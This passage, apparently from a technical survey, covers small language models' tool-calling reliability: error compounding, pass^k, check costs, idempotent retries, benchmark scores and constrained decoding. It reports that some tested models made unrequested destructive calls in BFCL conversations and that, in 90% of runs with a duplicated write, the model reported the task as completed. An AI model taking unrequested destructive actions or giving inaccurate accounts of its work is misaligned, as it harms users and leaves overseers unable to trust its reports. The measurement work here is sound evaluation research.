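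*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule by giving 19 models the same software tasks singly and in chains of up to 20. From the single-task scores, the rule predicts 41.4% success on chains of 20, but the models achieved 74.4%. That figure excludes two groups of chains containing cases no model passed, and including them lowers it to 60.9%. Part of the gap comes from the grading of chains, which skips some intermediate steps that the single tasks include. The rest probably comes from correlation, since a model that succeeds at the start of a chain tends to succeed later in it. None of the 19 models is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

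An error can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and, at each turn, a word whose number they had to add to a running total. The models had from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, this would have taken about 69 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation history. The more they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were affected too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and deleting the earlier history also helped models that answered directly. The task involves no real tools, but it suggests that small models may be at risk of this problem when they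 skip reasoning to save time.

A wrong value in a tool chain also carries over to later calls. If `find_events` returns the wrong meeting, `move_event` moves the wrong meeting even if its own call is correct. Models can repair some errors along the way. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on chemistry tools corrected a faulty call and sent it again after seeing the tool's response.

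A pipeline can also include error correction. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) got a model through 196 dependent tool calls by repeating each basic operation and comparing the answers. If a model wrote three drafts of each call, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote would be right 99.3% of the time. Ten voted calls in a row would then succeed in 93% of runs, instead of 60% without voting. The model does three times the work, and the vote has to come before execution so that an email, for instance, isn't sent three times. The vote also fails if the model misreads the tool description the same way in every draft.

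### Network procedures run as chains of calls

*Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of real tool calls on procedures from mobile phone networks. It used Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is strong at tool calling. The paper labels Qwen3-Coder-Next "3B", but that counts only the parameters active for each token, so the model needs more memory than a 3-billion-parameter model.

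In the short test, a model had to give a device its network address in three calls, one each to authorise the device, look up its fixed address and register it. Each model did this 50 times under each of four arrangements. The three larger models were mostly right, while the 0.8-billion-parameter model often repeated calls, stopped early or used tools from outside the procedure. The fastest and most reliable arrangement put the whole procedure inside one tool, so the model had to make only one call and ordinary code did the rest. Most of the remaining errors were the 0.8-billion-parameter model calling that tool more than once.

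For the long test, Garigipati and colleagues dropped the smallest model and offered the others 100 tools, each returning one measurement for a region. The models had to call 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 of them in a set order, with 30 runs per length.

| Model | Result as the chain lengthened |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | Sharp fall by 20 calls |
| Qwen 3.5, 35B | Sharp fall by 20 calls, and faster than the 9B model |
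| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Nearly perfect up to 30 calls, well down by 50 |

Every model got worse, and the 35-billion model's extra size did not help. In most failures, the model made its calls in the right order but stopped too early. A constant error rate per call would not produce this decline, because 97% success over 30 calls would imply 95% over 50. With only 30 runs per length, though, even a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 10%.

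The long test doesn't measure how an error in one call affects later calls, because every tool needed only the region's name and no call used another's result. A real chain could therefore do worse. But Garigipati and colleagues counted any departure from the set sequence as a failure, even a harmless repeated reading. A program that knows the procedure could also catch a premature stop by counting the calls.

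### What an average hides

A chain multiplies different calls within one task. A pipeline that handles the same kind of request every day also has to succeed at the same task repeatedly. For this, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced pass^k, the probability that *k* independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. It is the strict counterpart of pass@k, which needs only one success in *k* attempts. A test that runs each task *n* times and counts *c* successes estimates it as:

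```
pass^k = average over tasks of  C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(c, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs from the *c* successful ones. With six successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 for that task is 15/70, or 21%.

Two hypothetical pipelines both average 60% success. In the first, every task succeeds 60% of the time, so pass^4 is 0.6^4, or 13%. In the second, half the tasks always succeed and half succeed 20% of the time, so pass^4 is (1 + 0.2^4) / 2, or 50%. The second is much easier to run unsupervised, because the unreliable half can be identified and sent to a larger model or a person.

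Real results lie between these extremes. In 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61% on τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Its pass^8 would have been about 2% if all tasks had been equally hard. Yao and colleagues left out models with 7 and 13 billion parameters because the benchmark was too difficult for them. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.5% on *APIFlow-Bench* but scored 42.2% when all five attempts had to succeed, while leading models lost less than four percentage points.

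### When a check is worth its cost

A check before execution can stop some of these errors, but it takes time and sometimes blocks a good call. It pays when:

```
q × d × loss  >  cost of check + (1 − q) × b × cost of blocking a good call
```

Here *q* is the chance that a call is bad, *d* is the share of bad calls that the check catches, and *b* is the share of good calls that it blocks. As an example with invented numbers, suppose 5% of calls are bad, and the check catches 80% of them, blocks 2% of good calls, and costs one cent per call, mostly from waiting time.

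| | Calendar lookup | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a bad call | $0.10 | $100 |
| Cost of blocking a good call | $0.10 | $2 |
| Average loss avoided by the check | $0.004 | $4 |
| Average cost of check and blocked calls | $0.012 | $0.048 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

A plain schema check can be worth using even for the lookup call, because it costs almost nothing and rarely blocks a good call. For the payment call, the guard is worth using when a bad call would lose more than $1.20.

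When the stakes are high, the same guard is no longer enough. It misses a fifth of the bad calls, so 1% of all proposed payments are both bad and approved. Refusing every payment and having somebody make the good ones by hand would cost $1.90 on average, which is cheaper than trusting the guard once a bad payment would lose more than about $185. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that this pattern holds for imperfect checks in general. As the possible loss grows, the best choice moves from acting at once to checking first, and finally to not acting at all. If the check costs too much, checking first is never the best choice. In their example, a delivery address stored sixty days ago is good enough for routine documents but needs confirming before a valuable shipment.

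The guard's figures for real models are a matter for experiment. The condition also assumes that the check comes before the call.

### Retries that repeat the effect

Retrying a failed read call is usually an easy way to raise *p*, but with a write call it may be unclear whether the first attempt failed. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) lists three possibilities when a call times out and a quick lookup finds no effect: the call never ran, it is still running, or it has finished and the lookup is out of date. A plain retry duplicates the effect in the last two cases.

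The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the pipeline sends with a call so that the service runs the call only once, even if it arrives several times. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time period. The pipeline should store the key and reuse it for retries, because a key recomputed in the next period would be different and the service would treat the retry as a new order.

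Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured the effect in simulated billing, mail and other services with deliberately injected faults. Automatic retries by the connecting software lowered the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Offering a key on every write call cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Checking whether the call had gone through before retrying worked when only the confirmation was lost. In that case, six leading models duplicated the call in 0.5% of runs and two weaker ones in 18%. When the first request was still on its way, even the leading models duplicated it in 56% of runs. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the model reported the task as completed, so a person reading the final message would have had no reason to check for one.

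The pipeline should attach the key itself. In *RetryBench*, prompts included an extra, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the invalid one was labeled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labeled "Candidate recovery key". Neither study tested models known to be small.

### How many calls run before a person reacts

The number of calls that run before somebody can stop them equals the call rate times the reaction time. For example, if a pipeline makes two write calls per second and a person needs 30 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, 60 calls will have run by then. If 5% of calls are wrong, independently of each other, there will be three bad calls on average and a 95% chance of at least one. If the cause is systematic, such as a contact list that points to the wrong Dana, all 60 may be wrong. If nobody reads the log for an hour,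 7,200 calls will have run.

A pipeline can hold irreversible calls in a queue for those 30 seconds and run everything else immediately. This gives the person time to cancel the first bad email before it is sent, and it delays only the emails.

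## Benchmark scores: how often small models make the right call

The product rule uses *p*, the chance that one call is right. Benchmarks estimate *p* by giving a model requests with known answers and measuring the share it gets right. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), now in its fourth version, is one of the most cited benchmarks for tool calls. The same small model can score 87% on BFCL's single calls and 23% on its conversations, so a BFCL score means little unless the part of the benchmark is named.

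### Single calls

Each single-call test item consists of a request, one or more tool schemas and a reference answer. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) describes a checker that parses the model's text into an abstract syntax tree, then compares the function name and arguments with what the reference allows. For Dana's meeting, it would accept `move_event` with the right identifier and date in either order. It would reject `create_event`, and also `move_event` with the date of the following Friday. The checker doesn't have to run the functions, so the test can cover thousands of them.

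Experts wrote the functions and requests in the "non-live" part, and users contributed those in the "live" part. Other items test whether a model refrains from calling a tool when none of the available ones fit the request.

*TOUMAII* (2026), a November paper on training data for tool calls, reports that IBM's Granite 4.1 with 3 billion parameters gets 87.0% of the non-live items and 76.5% of the live ones right. The unmodified small model in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) scores 88.0% and 76.2%. It correctly makes no call on 88.8% of the non-live abstention items and 81.1% of the live ones. About one call in four is wrong on the live items, which are probably the better guide to a real pipeline because their requests come from users.

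Granite scores much lower on the other parts, with 23.0% on multi-turn conversations and 33.6% on tasks that require memory. Its overall score is 37.8%, almost 50 points below its non-live score.

### Conversations judged by the resulting state

The multi-turn part has 800 conversations in which a model uses simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app, a trading account and a travel agency. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) examined the program that scores them. After each user message, the program runs the model's calls on one copy of the services and the reference calls on another. The turn passes if both copies end in the same visible state and the model has obtained every result that the reference calls returned. A turn fails if the reference includes a call and the model makes none. One failed turn fails the whole conversation.

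There are four categories of 200 conversations each. The base and long-context categories give the model everything it needs. The other two withhold a required function or value for one turn and supply it on the next.

A base conversation has 5.7 reference calls on average. If Granite got each one right 76.5% of the time, as it did on live calls, the product rule would give it a 22% chance of getting them all right, close to its 23.0% score on the multi-turn part. The match is partly luck, since the two parts use different functions and a conversation can also fail because the model stops. But the calculation shows that a model's score can fall this far even if the calls in a conversation are no harder than single calls.

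Kovalenko and Redchych ran the official test package on 11 open models of up to 8 billion parameters and on two of Anthropic's Claude models, and published the results in November 2026. The table leaves out Falcon3-3B, which passed 1.0% of the tests, and Phi-4-mini, which passed none because the package could not recognise its calls. The last column adds their own stricter condition, explained below.

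| Model | Conversations passed | Passed without unrequested destructive calls or duplicate writes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 11.0% |
| xLAM-2-3B | 58.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.9% | 19.8% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 21.2% | 19.2% |
| Falcon3-7B | 4.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 70.1% | 53.6% |
| Granite-3.2-8B | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1% | 43.9% |
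| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9% | 59.1% |

Size explains only part of the differences. Salesforce trained the xLAM-2 models for conversations with tools, and the 3-billion-parameter version beats every other open model in the table except the larger Llama-xLAM-2-8B. Qwen3-8B comes third among the open models, but it writes long reasoning before each call, using about 4,100 tokens per base conversation compared with 316 for Llama-xLAM-2-8B. At 50 tokens a second, that takes 82 seconds instead of 6. Qwen3-0.6B is the closest in size to the models that can answer within a second on a phone, and it fails more than 95% of the conversations.

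Other measurements of Qwen3-4B agree fairly well. It scored 22.1% in *SAP* (2026), 23.6% in *PROOF-Gen* (2026) and 18.8% in *Synthesize and Reward* (2026). *PROOF-Gen* also tested Google's Gemma 4 E4B, which scored 12.5%. Among large models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored in the 60s in *SAP*, and GPT-5.2 scored 48.5%. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) measured only 34.0% for GPT-5.4, below an open model with 9 billion parameters. This odd result led them to examine how the benchmark treats questions.

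### Questions, unrequested changes and repeated runs

The user's messages in a BFCL conversation are scripted in advance, so the user never answers the model's questions. This matters most in the two categories that withhold something the model needs. By the benchmark's definition, the model should ask on the turn where it is missing, but Liu and Han found that the scorer skips that turn. The model therefore gets no credit for asking and loses nothing by guessing unless the guess damages a later state. If it asks again on the next turn instead of acting, the conversation fails.

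Each of these items has a twin in the base category, where the same request is complete. Liu and Han used 223 such pairs to measure whether models know when to act, counting only calls that change something and ignoring lookups:

```
decision accuracy = ½ × ( share of complete requests on which the model acts
                        + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back )
```

A model that always acts scores 50%, and so does one that never acts.

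| Model | Official score on these items | Acts when complete | Holds back when incomplete | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 32.7% | 83.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5% | 91.5% | 63.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7% | 97.8% | 56.5% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.9% | 83.4% | 52.0% | 67.7% |

The top three models are too close to rank with confidence, but Gemma, the smallest, is clearly behind. It attempted a change on almost half of the incomplete requests, and in an unsupervised pipeline the software would have executed each of these guesses.

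Liu and Han also added one instruction telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking. Its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, but its decision accuracy did not detectably change. A developer who tunes a model to this benchmark may therefore be training it to ask less often.

Extra calls do not lower the score either, as long as the final state is right. A model can delete a file and create it again, or post a message and remove it, and still pass. To find such calls, Kovalenko and Redchych ran each of the 128 functions and compared the services before and after. Two people and two language models then judged which changes were destructive, meaning that they cannot be undone or reach other people. They counted 24 of the functions as destructive.

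Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 293 destructive calls that were not in the reference solution, or about 37 per 100 conversations across 800 conversations. Many came when a needed function was missing and the model used a destructive one instead. If conversations with such calls count as failures, its score falls from 70.1% to 53.6%, below Claude Sonnet 5.5's 59.1%. The number of destructive calls depends heavily on the definition. Kovalenko and Redchych counted a function as destructive if any of the four judges called it that. Claude Haiku 5.5 made 201 such calls by that rule and 70 by one judge's own list, though the ranking of the models hardly changed. The count also doesn't measure harm, because a wrongly pressed brake pedal and a wrongly posted tweet each count once.

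Two changes to the test did little to make models more careful. Kovalenko and Redchych added the Model Context Protocol's hints about destructive and read-only tools to the function descriptions, but accuracy did not measurably change for any of the eight models they tried. They also let the scripted user answer the model, which raised Haiku's score by 4.4 points, mostly because it asked for clarification and got it. Models still rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six in which the user confirmed every such call.

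In repeated runs, *PROOF-Gen* found that overall scores moved by no more than 1.6 points. Individual results are less stable. Qwen3-8B passed 331 conversations in one of Kovalenko and Redchych's runs and 336 in another, but only 260 in both, so its pass^2 is about 33% and its average about 42%. (One of the two runs included the hints.)

Liu and Han list 31 items in the test with wrong reference answers. They also cite an audit of four tool-calling leaderboards, including BFCL, in which the scorer's results differed from people's judgments in 18.5% of cases.

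### τ²-bench: the state after a whole conversation

τ²-bench, the successor to the τ-bench of Yao and colleagues, places the model in customer service for an airline, a shop or a phone company. A language model plays the customer and can answer questions. Both sides can call tools, so in a telecom task the agent may have to talk the customer through a change on the customer's own phone. The agent also gets written company rules, such as a duty to confirm before cancelling, which makes this a test of forbidden calls as well as wrong ones.

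The verifier checks the state at the end of the conversation, whereas BFCL checks every turn against a reference. A τ²-bench agent can therefore ask a question, take different steps or correct a mistake and still pass. But a mistake that the agent later reverses does not affect the score, even if the customer would have noticed it. The simulated customer also varies from run to run, unlike BFCL's script.

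| Model and source | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, *Synthesize and Reward* | 26.8% | 35.1% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, *SAP* | – | – | – | 32.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after further training, *SAP* | – | – | – | 35.1% |

Large models score far higher. *SAP* reports averages in the 70s for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On LLM Stats' lists, Claude Opus 4.6 leads *Tau2 Telecom* with 99.3% and *Tau2 Retail* with 91.9%, and Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 leads *Tau2 Airline* with 76.5%. The developers reported all of these scores themselves, and LLM Stats had verified none of them.

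The exception is a newer small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2026. The team reports a score of 79.9% on τ²-bench. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench* lists unverified scores of 81.2% and 86.7% for models in the same family with 35 and 397 billion parameters, so the 4-billion-parameter model comes within seven points of one about a hundred times its size. Its overall score on BFCL version 4 is 50.3%.

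Mirai, which distributes a compressed version of the model, repeats Qwen's note that its airline scores use corrected tasks, so the 79.9% is not directly comparable with older results. The rise from about 30% to about 80% within one family of small models is still too large for corrected tasks alone to explain. Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 4B (Reasoning)* gives the model 92.1% on τ²-bench, based on data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The 12-point difference probably arises because Artificial Analysis runs only the telecom tasks.

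### What task-specific training achieves

Training raised FunctionGemma's accuracy from 58% to 85% on Mobile Actions, Google's own test of phone commands. The test examples were held out from the same dataset as the training examples, so they were new requests for tools the model had already been trained on. The trained model still gets about one call in seven wrong. Google recommends it for applications with a defined set of actions and gives no accuracy for tools outside that set.

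Ji's guide to training FunctionGemma shows how much depends on those examples. The model must choose between searching internal company documents and searching Google. Before training, it picked the wrong tool or offered to discuss the company's policy instead of looking it up. Training on half of the examples fixed this in the cases Ji shows. But if a developer splits a list sorted by tool, the model is trained on one tool and tested on the other, and Ji warns that it then performs catastrophically.

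*Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most informative results on unfamiliar tools. Researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models to find the right tools in collections too large for a prompt. The model first splits a request into steps. A keyword search then returns up to 15 candidate tools for each step, and the model picks one. Training began with examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, Meta's 402-billion-parameter model from April 2025. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for splitting requests into steps that brought the right tools near the top of the search results, and for picking the tool that matched the reference.

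The training data were 21,361 requests from ToolBench G3, a collection of 1,419 tools. The main test used 2,124 other requests for the same collection, and an answer counted only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools. The trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters reached 37.6%, 40.3% and 41.5%. Maverick reached 30.6% with the best of four ways of prompting it. Zhou and colleagues then tried the same models on other collections without further training:

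| Tool collection | How it relates to the training tools | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Qwen3-8B, trained | Maverick, best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | Same tools | 20.5% | 41.5% | 30.6% |
| ToolBench G2 | Same source, about 9% of tools shared | 11.2% | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| Gorilla | Different source, one tool per request | 8.0% | 29.9% | 16.0% |
| CRAFT | Different source, one tool per request | 53.4% | 69.0% | 47.9% |
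| TaskBench | Different domains, several tools | 55.3% | 72.8% | 80.6% |

Training helped on every collection, so the models learned more than the names of particular tools. The lead over Maverick disappeared on TaskBench, where the model had to plan several steps in an unfamiliar domain. Part of the lead on ToolBench may come from learning which tools that benchmark counts as necessary, since one extra tool makes the whole answer wrong. Even the best model failed more than half of the ToolBench requests. The study tested only tool selection, so the models did not fill in arguments or run anything. The method also assumes that no step needs another step's result, which rules out a request like Dana's.

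OPT-350M, a model Meta released in 2022, has a much larger lead on ToolBench. After one epoch of fine-tuning, it reached a pass rate of 77.55%, compared with 26.00% for ChatGPT and 30.18% for the better of two versions of ToolLLaMA. ToolLLaMA dates from 2023, and the ChatGPT version is probably from the same year, so the result is not evidence that a 350-million-parameter model can beat a current large one. It also does not extend to tools outside ToolBench. A pass rate is a looser measure than an exact match, so OPT-350M's score does not show that it selects tools better than Zhou and colleagues' models.

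Further training often raises some scores while lowering others. In *TOUMAII*, the 3-billion-parameter Granite was trained in eight separate rounds of 50,000 examples each. Every round lowered its overall BFCL score and its multi-turn score, although four of them raised live accuracy by about a point. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuning on uncleaned data lowered non-live accuracy by 57 points and improved abstention by 7 points. When fine-tuned on cleaned data, the same model stayed within 3.3 points of its original non-live accuracy and rose from 21.9% to 26.6% on multi-turn conversations.

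*Synthesize and Reward* raised Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL conversations by 10.2 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's by only 0.9 and Granite-4.1-8B's by 0.1. The training method also matters. In *SLCA-GRPO* (2026), which used version 3 of the benchmark, the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model scored 15.4% after training on example answers and 8.2% after a standard form of reinforcement learning.

Gains on one benchmark also carry over only partly to the other. The training in *SAP* raised Qwen3-4B's score by 8.3 points on BFCL conversations and 2.9 points on τ²-bench. Several 8-billion-parameter models still beat the trained model on BFCL, but most of them did no better than it on τ²-bench, where ToolACE-2-8B scored 17.5%.

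Leaked test items can make such gains look larger than they are. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent program's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the program's prompt contained examples from the test set.

A developer can also adapt the prompt instead of the model. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent program that shortens instructions, splits long sentences and removes phrases such as "please". For models below 1 billion parameters, it limits the prompt to 512 tokens, which would also cut prefill time. The rewriting gained 11.2% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but only 2.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one. With the whole program, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 63.07% over 13 benchmarks. These include reasoning and memory tests as well as tool calling, so the average can't serve as the *p* of a tool call.

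### The claim that small models match large ones

Sharma and Mehta claim that small models match or surpass large ones at tool calling when software constrains their output to the schema and validates it before execution. The values in their survey's table are illustrative, not measured; they describe them as "representative (fill with your measurements)". In the table, 97.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's calls execute without error, compared with 89.4% for a large model. This metric only counts whether a call runs, so an email sent to the wrong person would count as a success.

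The multi-turn results contradict the claim as a general statement. Of the 11 open models that Kovalenko and Redchych tested, eight passed fewer than a quarter of the conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 64.9%. The claim is more plausible for single calls. Granite scored 87% on the non-live part, so a large model could beat it by at most 13 points, and the Berkeley paper found in 2025 that leading models were already strong there.

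Two small models keep up with large ones in conversations. Qwen3.5-4B does so on τ²-bench, according to its developer, and Llama-xLAM-2-8B beats Sonnet on BFCL's official score. But on the 200 base conversations, Llama-xLAM-2-8B made 48 unrequested destructive calls, while Sonnet made 17.

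## Experiments on output format: valid calls and correct calls

Sharma and Mehta's claim depends on software that forces a model's output to fit the tool schema. The usual method is constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format. It produces valid calls, which the pipeline can parse and which have the fields and types the schema requires. Several experiments from 2026 measured validity and correctness separately, and in some of them forcing the format made more outputs valid and fewer correct.

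### Constrained decoding on a short call

Before the model starts writing, a program turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are allowed. For the calendar tools, the rules might require a call to open with a brace, name one of the four tools and then give that tool's required arguments. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes what then happens at each step:

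1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The program checks, for each token, whether the text so far plus that token could still become an allowed string.
3. It returns a mask with a one for each token that passes and a zero for each that fails. The software sets the probability of the failing tokens to zero.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain.

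Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as a formula:

```
p_constrained(token)  ∝  p(token) × (1 if the grammar allows the token, otherwise 0)
```

The sign ∝ means that the software scales the remaining probabilities up until they add to one. Suppose the lookup has returned `ev_481` and the model has written `{"name": "` so far. With invented probabilities, and treating each name as a single token, the next step looks like this:

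| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move_event` | 0.50 | Yes | 0.71 |
| `reschedule_event` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `create_event` | 0.20 | Yes | 0.29 |

The mask removes the nonexistent function `reschedule_event` but makes `create_event`, which is valid but wrong here, more likely. *Brief Is Better* (2026) measured this kind of error by forcing models to choose among valid function names. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still picked a wrong function in 24.5% of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 9.5%.

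The grammar doesn't check whether the arguments are correct either. It only requires `new_start` to be a string, so the right Friday, the following Friday and the word "soon" all pass. Required fields can even cause errors. The grammar forbids the closing brace until the model has written an `event_id`, so a model that skipped the lookup has to invent one.

### Fourteen tasks, five small models

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks: five on writing JSON (a common text format for structured data), three on matching a given schema, three on extracting data from documents and three on function calls. Each model did every task without constraints and with each of two constrained decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar. The table gives the unconstrained and XGrammar results.

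| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, XGrammar | Content score, unconstrained | Content score, XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Outlines also made every output valid, with content scores between 0.929 and 0.999. Each percentage is based on 14 outputs, so 78.6% means three were invalid.

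The constraint fully corrected answers that were wrong only in type. In the receipt task, Qwen3-0.6B and Phi-4-mini wrote prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. With the constraint, they could write only numbers there, and the numbers were right, so the task's content score rose from 0 to 1.

One of the function-call tasks required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B wrote only the search call, with or without constraints, and scored 0.2 each time. The schema accepted this because it required only at least one call. The 0.8 points lost on this task lower the average over 14 tasks by 0.057, which is the model's entire remaining shortfall. A schema that required two calls would have forced the model to write a second, but a developer would have to know in advance which requests need two.

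Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was an empty numbered list ("1. 2. 3. 4. 5."). Half of the function-call score was for choosing the right functions and half was for including the required parameters, regardless of what they contained. The content scores are therefore weak evidence about tool calls, and only three of the 14 tasks involved any.

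### What the mask costs in time

XGrammar adds little overhead. In Chavan's measurements, it compiled a schema into a grammar in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed generation by 1.6% to 3.7%. The exception was Qwen3-4B, which ran 8% faster, a difference within the variation of a single run. Outlines took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per schema on average, depending on the model, and 19.5 seconds at worst. It also slowed generation by 9% to 13% on four of the five models.

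At FunctionGemma's speed on the Pixel, a 30-token call takes about 0.2 seconds, so XGrammar's slowdown would add less than a hundredth of a second. Compile time matters more. A pipeline with a fixed tool list can compile the grammar once and reuse it, but one that picks five new tools for each request needs a new grammar nearly every time. With Outlines, the user would then wait seconds for the grammar to compile.

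Servers show a similar range. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) found that enforcing JSON made two 8-billion-parameter models 1.05 to 1.27 times slower on a recent version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) reports responses that took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long, also with vLLM. Verma measured tokens per second, while Galeone and colleagues timed whole responses, so longer outputs may explain part of the gap, and the software version probably matters too.

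### Valid calls on the Berkeley leaderboard

Verma also tested real function-call items, which were single calls from the Berkeley leaderboard, and scored the outputs with the leaderboard's checker. Each of the five runs used a different random seed and 40 items per category, so each figure is based on 200 outputs.

| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Abstains when no tool fits |
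|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, and the constraint did not change their correctness. Qwen gained 15.5 points in validity and 5.5 in correctness. Verma thinks the constraint probably recovered calls that had the right content but the wrong format, but only about a third of the newly valid calls can have been correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were already valid.

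Verma did not keep the version of the test package or the list of items, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. Verma also had to leave out a fourth model because the scorer could not read its calls. Despite these gaps, the abstention results are striking. Llama and Mistral are one point apart on correct calls, but Mistral made a call on more than half of the requests that no tool could serve.

### When the grammar makes abstention harder

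Chavan's schema required at least one call, so a pipeline that applied such a schema to every request could never abstain. Adding "None" to the allowed answers would make abstention possible, and Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether that is enough. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters received 200 requests twice, once with ten tools that included a suitable one and once with ten other tools, none of them suitable. In one condition the models answered freely in up to 256 tokens. In another they could write only one of the ten tool names or "None". The results below are for English. The unconstrained figures for the smallest and largest models were calculated from the differences that Lee reports.

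| Model | Right tool, free | Right tool, constrained | Correct "None", free | Correct "None", constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.0% | 43.0% | 65.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.8% | 45.0% | 77.0% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.9% | 72.5% | 57.0% | 48.2% |

Under the constraint, all three models chose the right tool more often but declined less often when they should have. Since a constrained model can only name a tool or write "None", the smallest one named a tool on 64.5% of the requests that no tool fitted. In Korean, only the 1.7-billion-parameter model clearly declined less often under the constraint.

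Most of the 4-billion-parameter model's large gain came from shortening its output. Lee added a third condition in which the model wrote freely but had to stop after one line, and that alone raised its tool selection score by 53.7 points. Restricting the tool names added only 5.9 points. The scorer marks an answer wrong if it names two or more tools, so the model had probably lost points by discussing several of them in its explanation.

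If a model gives a probability of 0.9 to starting a question to the user and 0.1 to starting a call, and the grammar allows only calls, the mask blocks the 0.9 and raises the probability of a call to 1. In an exploratory analysis, Lee found that the amount of blocked probability strongly predicted which abstentions the constraint would spoil when it was above about 48%, but did not predict them below that. A pipeline could record the blocked probability and send a request to a larger model or a person when it is high, though Lee did not test such a rule.

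### The constraint tax

If a format only wrapped an answer, enforcing it could not make the answer worse. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that it often does in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and defines the loss as:

```
tax = max( 0, accuracy with the baseline format − accuracy with the enforced format )
```

Three models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion) each attempted 1,000 generated problems in arithmetic, logic, string handling, object tracking and simple tool arguments. The baseline prompt asked for JSON without enforcing it. Enforcing a schema with a single answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

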